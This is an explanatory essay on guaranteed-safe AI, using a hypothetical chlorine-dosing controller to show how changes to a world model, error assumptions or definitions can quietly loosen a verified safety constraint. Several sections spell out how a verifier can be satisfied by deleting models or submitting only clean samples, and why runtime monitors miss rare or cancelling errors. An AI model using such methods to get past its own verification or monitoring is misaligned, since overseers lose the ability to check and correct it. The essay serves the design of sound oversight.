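# Loosening verified AI safety constraints by changing the world model or definitions

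## What a verified safety guarantee depends on

In guaranteed-safe AI, an AI system carries a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that its probability of causing a certain kind of harm does not exceed a given limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a family of research proposals that share three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* formally states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

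A verified safety guarantee holds relative to the world model. A specification about harm gets its meaning from a model of how harm comes about and a definition of what counts as harm. If somebody replaces the model or rewrites the definition, the specification can begin to permit behaviour it used to forbid, even though its text is unchanged. Few authors have written about this problem directly. Most of the material for an answer comes from the framework's own definitions, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of computer systems) and the experience of institutions whose rules changed meaning in a similar way.

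### A water works

Dalrymple and colleagues list the water supply among the critical infrastructure that their approach could help to secure. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI controller sets the chlorine dose at a water works every hour. Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive, and too much is itself harmful. The parties responsible for the works have agreed on a safety text, which requires that the yearly probability that the controller harms a consumer be at most 1 in 1,000 in every model of the agreed class.

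The models in the class differ only in the yearly probability that a surge of sewage reaches the intake. Nobody knows this number well, so the class contains a model for every value from 1% to 4%. One dosing policy keeps a steady dose around the clock. If a surge comes, it has a 2% chance of letting through enough pathogens to harm someone. The other policy saves money by cutting the dose at night, which raises that chance to 5%. The limit has to hold in every model, including the worst one, where the probability of a surge is 4%. In that model, the yearly probability of harm is 4% × 2%, or 0.8 in 1,000, for the steady dose, which passes, and 4% × 5%, or 2 in 1,000, for the night-time cut, which fails.

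The same calculation for a narrower and a wider class gives other verdicts:

| Yearly probability of a surge, across the class | Steady dose, worst case | Night-time cut, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 0.3 in 1,000 (passes) | 0.75 in 1,000 (passes) |
| 1% to 4% | 0.8 in 1,000 (passes) | 2 in 1,000 (fails) |
| 1% to 10% | 2 in 1,000 (fails) | 5 in 1,000 (fails) |

The safety text is identical in all three rows.

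### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues make this dependence explicit in Appendix B of their paper. Let *S* be the set of world states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations.

- A **policy** π is a rule for choosing actions. It takes the history of observations and past actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A **world model** *m* is a function from *S* × *A* to sets of probability distributions over *O* × *S*. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of distributions over what the system observes and which state the world enters.
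- A **safety specification** ψ is a function from Π × *M* to the interval [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and *M* the set of all world models.
- A **verifier** *V* is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*). Its output is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, for instance an interval around the true value.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩, on condition that *V*(π, *m*) lies in "some permissible set".

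The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. People can estimate a probability for some unknowns, but for others nobody can defend a single figure (economists call this Knightian uncertainty). The honest course in the second case is to keep a whole range of figures and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. A set of distributions that all count as possible is called a *credal set*. At the water works, *s* is the condition of the raw water, tanks and pipes, *a* is the dose for the next hour, and *m*(*s*, *a*) contains one distribution for every surge rate in the range. The safety text's "class of models" is therefore, in the notation of Appendix B, a single world model that outputs sets. The function ψ returns the highest yearly probability of harm that the sets allow, and a result is permissible if it is no greater than 0.001.

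ψ takes two arguments, but the agreed text fixes only the function and the limit. Until somebody supplies *m*, there is no number to compare with the limit, so no dosing policy passes or fails. If the class of models contains every conceivable model, it includes one in which any dose poisons somebody, and no policy passes. If the class is empty, the requirement holds trivially "in every model", and every policy passes, including one that never adds chlorine. Two modelling assumptions that contradict each other will produce an empty class. Appendix B does not exclude this, since the empty set is also a set of distributions, though a competent verifier would presumably flag it.

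An earlier document shows the model inside the formula itself. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that the UK government sponsors. His sample specification reads, slightly simplified:

E_ω [ ∃*v*: Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

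Here ω stands for one way all the unknowns might turn out. The formula bounds the probability that someone is harmed under the AI controller but would not have been if the AI had done nothing. The term WorldModel occurs twice, and the second occurrence is easy to overlook. At a water works, "doing nothing" might mean shutting off the supply or pumping untreated water. If the modellers choose untreated water, most people who fall ill from a weak dose would have fallen ill anyway, so the formula does not count them. This choice is made in the model and does not appear in the formula.

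Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verification without a world model can still cover relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. "The controller never orders more than 4 milligrams per litre" is such a rule, and changing the model of the sewage cannot weaken it. But the rule constrains only the number sent to the pump. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model is necessary to verify outcomes, such as whether 4 milligrams per litre harms anyone.

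### The permitted set and loosening

All the policies that pass verification under a given model, set of definitions and specification make up the *permitted set*. The term builds on the "permissible set" of Appendix B, which is a set of acceptable verifier results and not of policies. For the water works, with the definitions held fixed, it is

Perm(*m*) = { π ∈ Π : *V*(π, *m*) ⊆ [0, 0.001] }.

A *loosening* is a change that adds at least one policy to the permitted set. Going from the second row of the table to the first is a loosening because it adds the night-time cut.

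A change is a loosening if it permits any policy that was previously forbidden, even if the permitted set becomes smaller. Suppose that in a revised model, sewage surges are rarer than before but chlorine by-products are more dangerous. The night-time cut may become permitted while a dozen heavy-dosing policies become forbidden. Most people would call the new regime stricter, but it is still a loosening because the controller can now make the night-time cut.

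Widening the set of permitted policies matters even if the current controller hasn't changed, because developers search that set for new controllers. Dalrymple's plan includes a training loop, similar to reinforcement learning, that produces a controller the verifier can certify. If the loop also rewards savings on chlorine, it is likely to settle on the night-time cut once that policy passes verification.

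Some loosening is justified. If ten years of sampling show that surges reach the intake in at most 1.5% of years, then the range up to 4% was too cautious, and a more accurate model rightly permits more. In a milder case, the model doesn't change. The appendix allows for verifiers that run indefinitely and produce increasingly accurate estimates. Such a verifier might bound the steady dose's risk between 0.6 and 1.3 in 1,000 after an hour, and between 0.7 and 0.9 in 1,000 after a day. The policy would fail after an hour and pass after a day, even though its risk under the model was within the limit the whole time.

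Whether the permitted set grew is therefore a separate question from whether those entitled to amend the specification approved the growth. An engineer might narrow the range after ten years of careful sampling or because the chlorine budget is tight. The resulting permitted set is the same, and in either case the engineer could have done so without the agreement of anyone outside the engineering office.

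The guarantee also depends on whether the new model is true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If a policy provably satisfies a specification over *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chlorine controller makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, which is very optimistic for a model of a river, the bound is about 99.13%. The probability that the proof no longer applies could then be as high as 0.87%, nearly nine times the total risk that the safety text allows. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 would require a model that is wrong in no more than about one hour in nine million. Evidence about the model should therefore weigh heavily with whoever approves a change to it, though it does not settle who should have that role.

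### Who may change the model

An *amendment procedure* is the agreed process for changing a specification, including its voters, thresholds and notice periods. The water works might require sixty days' notice and a two-thirds majority of a board that includes the city council and the health regulator. Nobody could then quietly raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. But moving from the second row of the table to the first would also allow the night-time cut, and it is much less clear that the board would have to vote on that move. The text refers to the "agreed" class without specifying whose agreement counts.

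The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not close this gap. In the main text of their paper Dalrymple and colleagues attach three criteria to it:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society is willing to accept, and ideally people settle that by deliberating together.
2. The verifier backs with numbers the claim that the system meets the specification, as judged by the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively, which means erring on the side of including too many possibilities.

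Deliberation appears only in the first criterion, as an ideal. The third criterion sets a demanding standard of completeness, but someone has to judge which effects are relevant, and the definition does not assign that judgement to anyone. Because conservative over-approximation deliberately includes too much in the model, there is always something to remove, and each removal can be made in good faith and improve the model's accuracy.

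The formal version gives some protection. Because the model is part of the tuple, changing the model creates a new system that the old certificate doesn't cover, so engineers must verify again. But they don't have to ask again, and the night-time cut will pass verification against the new model.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, or its relevant parts, to be open to audit or to monitoring at run time. They also see a benefit in requiring developers to state their assumptions, which the regulator and society at large can then challenge. This right to challenge is useful, but it is weaker than a requirement of prior consent because the challenger has to notice the change.

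Dalrymple's programme plan comes closer to joint control. In his diagram, changes to the specification come from collective deliberation, while changes to the mathematical models come from expert users, scientific papers and data. Both go into one version-control system, where humans audit and review every change. The output is labelled "full safety specification, including *I*", where *I* is the family of plausible conditions in the deployment environment. That label makes the model class part of the specification, so one could argue that any procedure for amending the specification also covers the model class. The plan also includes a "sociotechnical gate", where stakeholders would deliberate on acceptable risk and make go/no-go decisions on each new deployment. They could stop a controller whose constraints have been loosened, provided they know that the model has changed since they last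 met. Code review is a different safeguard, because reviewers check whether a change is correct, not whether the people who bear the risk accept it.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals on the social side of the programme, later divided the labour along similar lines. It envisages tools with which domain experts develop and refine world models and specifications, and separate interfaces through which diverse stakeholders deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. The idea is sensible, because how much risk is acceptable is a matter of values, while how fast chlorine decays in a pipe is a matter of fact and should not be put to a vote. But the width of the model class is partly a matter of both. Whether to include a surge rate of 4% that the data neither support nor exclude depends on how much caution people want, which is very close to what the 1-in-1,000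 limit was meant to settle.

### Where the work stands

Nobody has yet had to settle this for a full system of the kind Dalrymple planned, and ARIA no longer intends to build one in its original form. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keep it within agreed specifications. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway.

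Version 2.0 of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), sets out the current plan. In it, Ammann confirms that £18 million has moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, which is to include versioned storage of models and specifications. She adds that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and starts with cybersecurity. Water and wastewater operations are among the other possible applications. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

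The question of authority remains under the narrower programme. Ammann expects the "trust base" to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over finding proofs, and she wants people to audit both carefully. Like the earlier documents, she names acceptable risks and safety specifications as subjects for stakeholders to deliberate on, but she does not name the world model.

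## Changes to how the model says the world behaves

Engineers can loosen a verified constraint by changing how likely certain events are in the model, or which causes lead to which effects, while leaving every category and definition as it was. At the water works, they might revise the odds of a sewage surge or the speed at which chlorine decays in the pipes. If the guarantee is a worst case over a class of models, removing a model from the class can loosen the constraint but never tighten it.

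### Removing models from the class

Let *C* be the class of models, and let *h*(π, *m*) be the yearly probability that policy π harms someone if model *m* is correct. The computed risk is the worst case:

R(π, *C*) = max { *h*(π, *m*) : *m* ∈ *C* }

(For an infinite class, the least upper bound takes the place of the maximum.) Now take a smaller class *C*′ that contains only models from *C*. Every harm rate that occurs in *C*′ also occurs in *C*, so the largest rate in *C*′ cannot exceed the largest rate in *C*:

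R(π, *C*′) ≤ R(π, *C*)

This holds for every policy, so any policy that met the limit under *C* still meets it under *C*′, and some policies that failed may now pass. Adding models, by contrast, can only raise the computed risk and shrink the permitted set. A revision that removes some models and adds others can loosen or tighten the constraint, and finding out which requires running the verifier.

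Suppose the water works has three models of its pipe network, one with sound pipes, one with worn pipes and one with corroded pipes. Corroded pipes use up chlorine before the water reaches the last houses. In sound pipes the chlorine persists, so a heavier dose produces more harmful by-products. The table gives invented harm rates per 1,000 for the current controller and for a policy with a heavier dose.

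| Policy | Sound pipes | Worn pipes | Corroded pipes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current controller | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 (fails) |
| Heavier dose | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 (fails) |

If the engineers delete the model with corroded pipes, the current controller's worst case drops to 0.6 per 1,000 and it passes, even though the safety text, the controller and the pipes have not changed.

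If they delete the model with sound pipes instead, the current controller's worst case stays at 1.4, but the heavier dose's worst case becomes 0.7, so that dose is now permitted. A reviewer who reran the verifier only on the current controller would wrongly conclude that the deletion had no effect. To rule out a loosening, the reviewer has to consider every policy that a developer might later submit.

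A class can also shrink without losing a whole model. The world model returns a separate set of distributions for each state and action, and removing one distribution from one set, such as the one that covers a burst main during a frost, shrinks the class. A less visible method is to link the sets together. Verification work usually assumes, as *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* does (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026), that any admissible distribution can apply at each step, regardless of which ones applied before. The pipes could then behave as if they were corroded in one hour and sound in the next. An engineer who decides that the pipes stay in one condition all year removes every sequence in which their condition changes. That assumption is probably right, but it still narrows the class, which can make the worst case less severe but never more severe.

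### A smaller assumed error

The models in the class may all be wrong, and the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ allows for this, where ε is the highest assumed chance of a model error per step and *n* is the number of steps. For *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, a certified policy will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least 0.905. If the engineers lower ε to 0.00001, the bound rises to 0.990. If the required probability were 0.95, the policy would fail with the first value of ε and pass with the second.

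Nothing inside the model has changed, and the old proof is still valid. The number ε reflects how much users trust the model, and the verifier cannot check it. It is tempting to adjust ε under pressure because doing so requires no new mathematics and a tenfold improvement looks like a detail in an appendix.

Shortening the period that the guarantee covers has the same effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal. This makes verification easier and gives people regular opportunities to stop the system. With ε back at 0.0001, a deployment of 100 steps also has a bound of 0.990, but ten such deployments in a row have a combined bound of 0.905 again. If the specification sets its limit per deployment, the operator can meet it by splitting the year into shorter deployments.

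Carrying ε over from one controller to the next is also a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier driving. At the water works, engineers could estimate ε from years of steady dosing. But a looser permitted set allows policies such as a night-time cut, which put the network in conditions that the old data hardly cover, so the estimate is least reliable for the newly permitted policies.

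### A missing causal path

Suppose the chlorine dose also affects how much lead dissolves from old house connections. The current controller's worst-case risk is 0.6 per 1,000 from pathogens and 0.7 per 1,000 from lead, or about 1.3 in total, so the controller fails. If a modeller removes the link between dose and lead, the model still contains lead, but as a background hazard that the controller does not influence. The safety text limits only the harm that the controller causes, so illnesses from lead no longer count and the controller passes at 0.6.

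A wide class of models gives no protection if the link is missing from all of them. Engineers who are unsure of the surge rate can include models with every rate from 1% to 10% and still leave the effect on lead out of all of them. The framework requires the world model to cover all relevant effects, but a verifier works only with the effects it is given.

Models learned from data can lack a causal path even when they predict well. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that learned world models capture statistical regularities but often leave out causal dependencies, operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds. In her example, an autonomous vehicle's model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety argument has to establish what happens when visibility itself gets worse. The water works could have the same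 problem. If its operators have only ever reduced the dose in cold weather, when few pathogens grow, the records will show healthy customers whenever the dose was low. A safety check using a model that accurately reproduces those records could then certify a low dose in August.

### Stronger assumptions about the environment

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) identifies three assumptions behind most safety proofs for cars, trains and similar machines. The first is that the system already knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as the positions of obstacles. The second is that the designer knows what every other agent might do. The third is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects that matter for safety. Strengthening any of these assumptions removes possibilities from the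 model.

Their own example is a car that must never pass a stop sign. From the equations of motion they obtain a rule for when the car may still accelerate:

2*bd* ≥ *v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*At*² + 2*tv*)

Here *d* is the distance to the sign, *v* the speed, *b* the braking deceleration, *A* the greatest acceleration and *t* the longest time between two decisions. For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 m/s², and has a controller that decides every tenth of a second. If the model sets *b* to 5 m/s², the car may accelerate only while it is at least 11.4 metres from the sign. If the model sets *b* to 8 m/s², the car may accelerate until it is 7.5 metres away. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop. The verifier would therefore certify a car that can no longer stop in time, even though the specification still forbids it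 to pass the sign.

Changing the assumptions about people can loosen a constraint in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to hold for each one. At the water works, the set might include a night operator sleeping through an alarm. If the modellers decide that operators always respond within an hour, they remove that behaviour from the set, and policies that depend on a prompt response become permissible.

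It can be hard to tell a harmless assumption from one that rules out a failure the controller is supposed to prevent. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank whose level must stay between zero and a maximum. The controller chooses the net flow. The model includes the condition that the level is never below zero, and a run cannot continue past the point where it would break this condition. This is reasonable because a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water, but it also means that the specification's lower bound holds whatever the controller does. Now suppose someone adds a similar-looking condition that the level never exceeds the maximum. Every run that would overflow the tank then stops at the maximum, so the verifier will certify a controller that leaves the inlet open forever.

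Contradictory assumptions are the extreme case of this, because they leave no models in the class and every policy passes. A claim about all runs of a model is true if there are no runs, which logicians call *vacuous truth*. Suppose the model assumes that the tank can hold 40 litres, that it starts with at least 50 and that it does not start overfull. No run can begin, so the verifier can prove that the tank never overflows, that it always overflows, or any other claim about all its runs. If the contradiction is instead in the conditions on the controller's choices, the tank has a starting state but can never leave it, so the verifier certifies any property that holds at the start.

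Kurečka and colleagues exclude the most obvious contradictions by requiring that the model allow at least one distribution after every history. A verifier can also test whether the model has any runs before attempting a proof. Such tests take little effort and are worthwhile, but they would not detect the condition that stops the water at the brim, because a model with that condition still has many runs.

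### Learning from evidence

Models should change when people learn something. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Bayesian learning, which gives each candidate model a weight and updates the weights as data come in. They note that training can continue while the system runs. If the safety specification limits the weighted average of risk across the candidate models, the permitted set changes with the data.

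Suppose there are two models of the river, with harm rates of 2 and 0.2 per 1,000, and that the engineers initially consider them equally likely. The average is 1.1 per 1,000, so the controller fails. They then collect evidence that favours the second model by 4 to 1. The weights become 20% and 80%, and the new average is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 per 1,000.

The controller passes. If the evidence is sound, the loosening is justified, because the river is safer than people feared.

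A ratio of 4 to 1 could come from two clean river samples, if each sample is clean with probability 0.8 under the low-risk model and 0.4 under the high-risk model. Each clean sample then favours the low-risk model by 2 to 1, so two favour it by 4 to 1. A dirty sample has probability 0.2 under the low-risk model and 0.6 under the high-risk model, so it favours the high-risk model by 3 to 1. An engineer who takes two samples and finds both clean will correctly arrive at 0.56.

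Another engineer takes four samples, two clean and two dirty. Together they favour the high-risk model by 9 to 4 and raise the average to about 1.45 per 1,000. If the engineer submits only the clean ones, the calculation again gives 0.56 per 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, and the model is identical to the honest one. An auditor could detect the omission only from records of how many samples the engineer took and why some are missing.

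Under a worst-case guarantee, the same samples don't change the risk figure. The worst case over the two river models stays at 2 per 1,000 until somebody decides that the high-risk model is implausible enough to remove. This is more cautious than using an average, and other people can at least notice when a model is removed, whereas an average can drift below the limit gradually with each batch of data.

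The monotonicity result also fails under averaging. If the engineers split the low-risk river model into two variants that differ only in some irrelevant detail, and give all three models equal weight, the average falls from 1.1 to 0.8 per 1,000 and the controller passes without any evidence. Adding optimistic models therefore loosens the constraint under an averaging rule, though not under a worst-case rule, so a reviewer has to examine additions to the class as well as removals.

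### Whether monitoring would expose a wrong model

Runtime monitoring might expose a false model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking for signs that the world model is inaccurate while the AI system runs, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. If the pipes are corroded and somebody has deleted the model that allows for corrosion, the measurements should soon differ from what the remaining models predict.

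Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method is a rigorous version of this idea. It starts from a safety proof and produces a monitor that checks whether the proof still applies. In the water tank, let *x* be the level, *L* the maximum level, *f* the net flow in litres per second and *T* the longest time between two decisions. The pipes can carry at most 1 litre per second in either direction.

1. Engineers prove offline that every run of the model keeps the level between 0 and *L*. The proof relies on a rule that the controller never chooses a flow above (*L* − *x*)/*T*, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.
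2. The method then turns the question round. Given two successive measurements, is there at least one run of the model that leads from the first to the second?
3. A theorem prover simplifies this question as far as it can. Whatever it can prove in general drops out, and what remains is plain arithmetic on measured values. If *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ are the new level, the chosen flow and the elapsed time, the main conditions are −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*L* − *x*)/*T*, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ and 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ *T*. Neither level may be negative.
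4. While the system runs, the monitor inserts the measured values. If a condition fails, a fallback action that the engineers have already proved safe replaces the controller's choice.

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, its maximum is 100, and the controller sets the inflow every 10 seconds. It may choose an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.3, the level should be 98 litres ten seconds later. A reading of 99 means that water is coming in from a source the model does not include, and the monitor triggers the fallback.

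Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every successive pair of measurements passes, the current state is safe. They also explain that monitoring the safety condition alone is not enough, because an alarm that sounds when the tank overflows comes too late. ModelPlex therefore has two further monitors. One checks each command before it reaches the valves, and the other checks whether a small departure from the model could make the next state unsafe. The second monitor works only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

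According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex checks this continually with a monitor, which counteracts some loosenings. If an engineer narrows the model to get a policy through the verifier, the monitor accepts a narrower range of measurements, so a false narrowing should cause more alarms. Widening the tolerances would stop the alarms, but the model would then allow more behaviour, which would make the proof harder.

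This protection lasts only while the proof and the monitor use the same tolerances. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a monitor to carry guarantees from an abstract model over to the Autoware driving software. One of its research questions is which accuracy parameters let the software's actual driving conform well to the monitor's constraints. If a team sets its tolerances by what its software achieves, it has to check that the proof still holds with those tolerances.

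### Why rare harms escape a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer show that their safety result still holds if quantities that are irrelevant to the model, such as the water temperature, change arbitrarily. Without this guarantee, a monitor would be useless outside a laboratory. But the model determines which quantities count as irrelevant. If it leaves out the dose's effect on lead levels, they can rise for years without triggering an alarm.

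Probabilities cause a different difficulty, because ModelPlex checks whether the model allows what has just happened. A model with a yearly harm rate of 0.6 per 1,000 allows both a year with an illness and a year without one, and so does a model with a rate of 1.4. If the pipes are corroded and the true rate is 1.4, the chance of ten years without harm is 98.6%, compared with 99.4% if the rate were 0.6, so a clean record over that period hardly distinguishes the two.

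If harm occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* = 0.001, which requires about 3,000 trials without harm. The limit at the water works is yearly, so each trial takes a year. Three hundred comparable works could provide the evidence in ten years if no one was harmed at any of them.

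The same calculation applies to the assumed model error. To support an ε of 0.0001, the model must be right for about 30,000 steps in a row, or 3.4 years of hourly decisions. An ε of 0.00001 requires 34 years. Fulton and colleagues consider a purely statistical safety case for self-driving cars intractable for this reason, and add that even a slight change to the system would require complete recertification.

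Recent monitors for probabilistic models make better use of the data. Kurečka and colleagues describe theirs as a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation, at odds that give no expected profit under any distribution the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the model is right, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs. If the model is wrong and the bets are good, the wealth grows exponentially, and the alarm comes after about

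log(1/α) / *g*

steps, where *g* is the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per step. In their example, an agent moves along a line, and the model puts the chance that a step to the right succeeds between 65% and 85%. A wind that the model omits raises it to 95%. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip exposes the error in about 67 steps, with α at 5%.

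For the pipe network, the formula gives very different delays depending on what the monitor measures. Suppose that chlorine at the last houses is too low in at most 5% of hours in the remaining models, but in 20% of hours in the corroded pipes. The best possible bet then grows at a rate of about 0.14 per hour, and the alarm comes within a day. If the monitor counts only illnesses, it has to distinguish a yearly rate of 1.4 per 1,000 from one of 0.6 per 1,000. The best growth rate is then about 0.00039 per year, and the alarm takes about 7,750 years of operation, even for a gambler who knows the true rate in advance.

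The reply is partly right, because monitoring can quickly expose a false model if the error affects something that sensors measure often, and a well-run water works would certainly measure chlorine at the last houses. But monitoring cannot quickly expose an error in the step from low chlorine to illness, because illnesses are rare. Engineers who make that step look safer in the model can expect that monitoring will not reveal the error within their lifetimes.

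Monitors can miss frequent errors too. The limit on false alarms does not restrict missed ones, and Kurečka and colleagues point out that a bet that never gains anything also satisfies it. For their experiments, they collected 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor, given the true environment, raised an alarm. Their own general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these. A monitor that bets based on how well the observations fit the predicted probabilities missed 15.8%, and one that learns each transition separately missed 21.5%.

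The windy line also shows how a monitor can miss errors in the model. The wind makes steps to the right succeed more often than predicted and steps to the left less often. If the agent goes in both directions equally often, the two errors cancel in the overall success rate, and a monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities cannot detect the wind. It can if its data also include the agent's position. Similarly, a monitor at a water works that ignores the date could miss that a model understates the risk in summer and overstates it in winter. The choice of what data the monitor uses therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the model.

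Other recent proposals would monitor the assumptions themselves. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists uncertainty bounds and the consistency of the world model's states among the properties to check while a system runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. It also warns that monitors can fail because they cover too little, use the wrong thresholds or raise too many alerts. For the pipe network, the record might name the assumption that the mains are not corroded, an hourly chlorine reading at the last houses as the signal, and the health regulator as the authority. An engineer could still delete the model with corroded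 mains, but the assumption behind the deletion would be recorded along with a way to test it.

An alarm also leads to a further change of model. Mitsch and Platzer advise people to revise the model if violations are frequent, because this indicates that it is inadequate. Fulton and colleagues would go further and have the system work out why its predictions failed, build a corrected model and derive new, provably correct control rules from it. In exploratory experiments with a video game, a version of their software that learned the effects of its own actions produced much better safety constraints than the designers' initial assumptions did. This is encouraging for accuracy, but such a system rewrites its own world model while it runs, and each rewrite can loosen the constraints without anyone proposing a change.

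## Changes to the categories the model uses

When engineers revise only the probabilities in a model, the verifier can still use the old specification to compute a new answer, but when they switch to a model that represents different things, the specification may refer to something the new model doesn't contain. A model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states it can represent. The old model of the water works might contain only households on the mains, so "consumer" in the safety text means a member of one of those households. A more detailed model might contain individual people, tanker lorries and irrigation pipes. Somebody then has to decide which of these people are consumers before the verifier can compute anything.

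Engineers have reasons to make the ontology either more abstract or more detailed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to state and verify, but may predict less accurately. They require enough detail to express the specification, a requirement that many models can meet. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification covers many problems of differing difficulty, a large group of which involve changes in how fine-grained the model is.

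If a term is left untranslated, the verifier will stop with an error, which is not dangerous in itself. Translating the term removes the error, but a poor translation can permit policies that the old model ruled out.

### De Blanc's method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc proposed a five-step method for computing a translation. He wrote about an agent whose goal refers to the states of its old model, but the method works equally well for a harm score.

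1. Write both models as *finite state models*. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends on the new state, in both cases with some randomness. A matrix *T*ˣ holds the transition probabilities for each action *x*, and a matrix *A* holds the probabilities of the readings. Both models must have the same actions and readings.
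2. Look for a mapping φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If *U* gives the score of each old state, then *U* ∘ φ gives each new state the average score of the old states it corresponds to.
3. Look for a second mapping, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not be an exact inverse.
4. Test the pair by simulation. Translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. The outcome should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.
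5. Choose the pair with the smallest total mismatch.

De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), which is zero if *Q* reproduces *P* exactly and infinite if *Q* rules out something that *P* allows. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total is

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

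(The two sensor terms follow his explanation in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each, with which the matrix dimensions generally don't match.)

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values and kept the best result. In that result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the middle cell is split about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal scores the right end 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as intended.

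De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. A more serious limitation for safety work is that *U* doesn't appear in the formula. The criterion compares states by how they behave and what the sensors show, but not by how good or bad they are.

### States that behave alike

Suppose a reserve tank at the water works leaks a little untreated water into an outlet pipe. A valve sends this water either to a drain, where it harms nobody, or to the houses, where it has a 1.6 in 1,000 chance of harming someone each year. The controller can hold the valve in place or switch it. The only sensor is a flow meter upstream of the valve, which gives the same reading whichever way the valve is set.

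The engineers replace this model with a learned one that also has two states, A and B. Holding keeps the state the same, switching swaps A and B, and the meter reads the same in both. Currently, the valve points to the drain and the learned model is in state A, so the correct translation is "drain" for A and "houses" for B.

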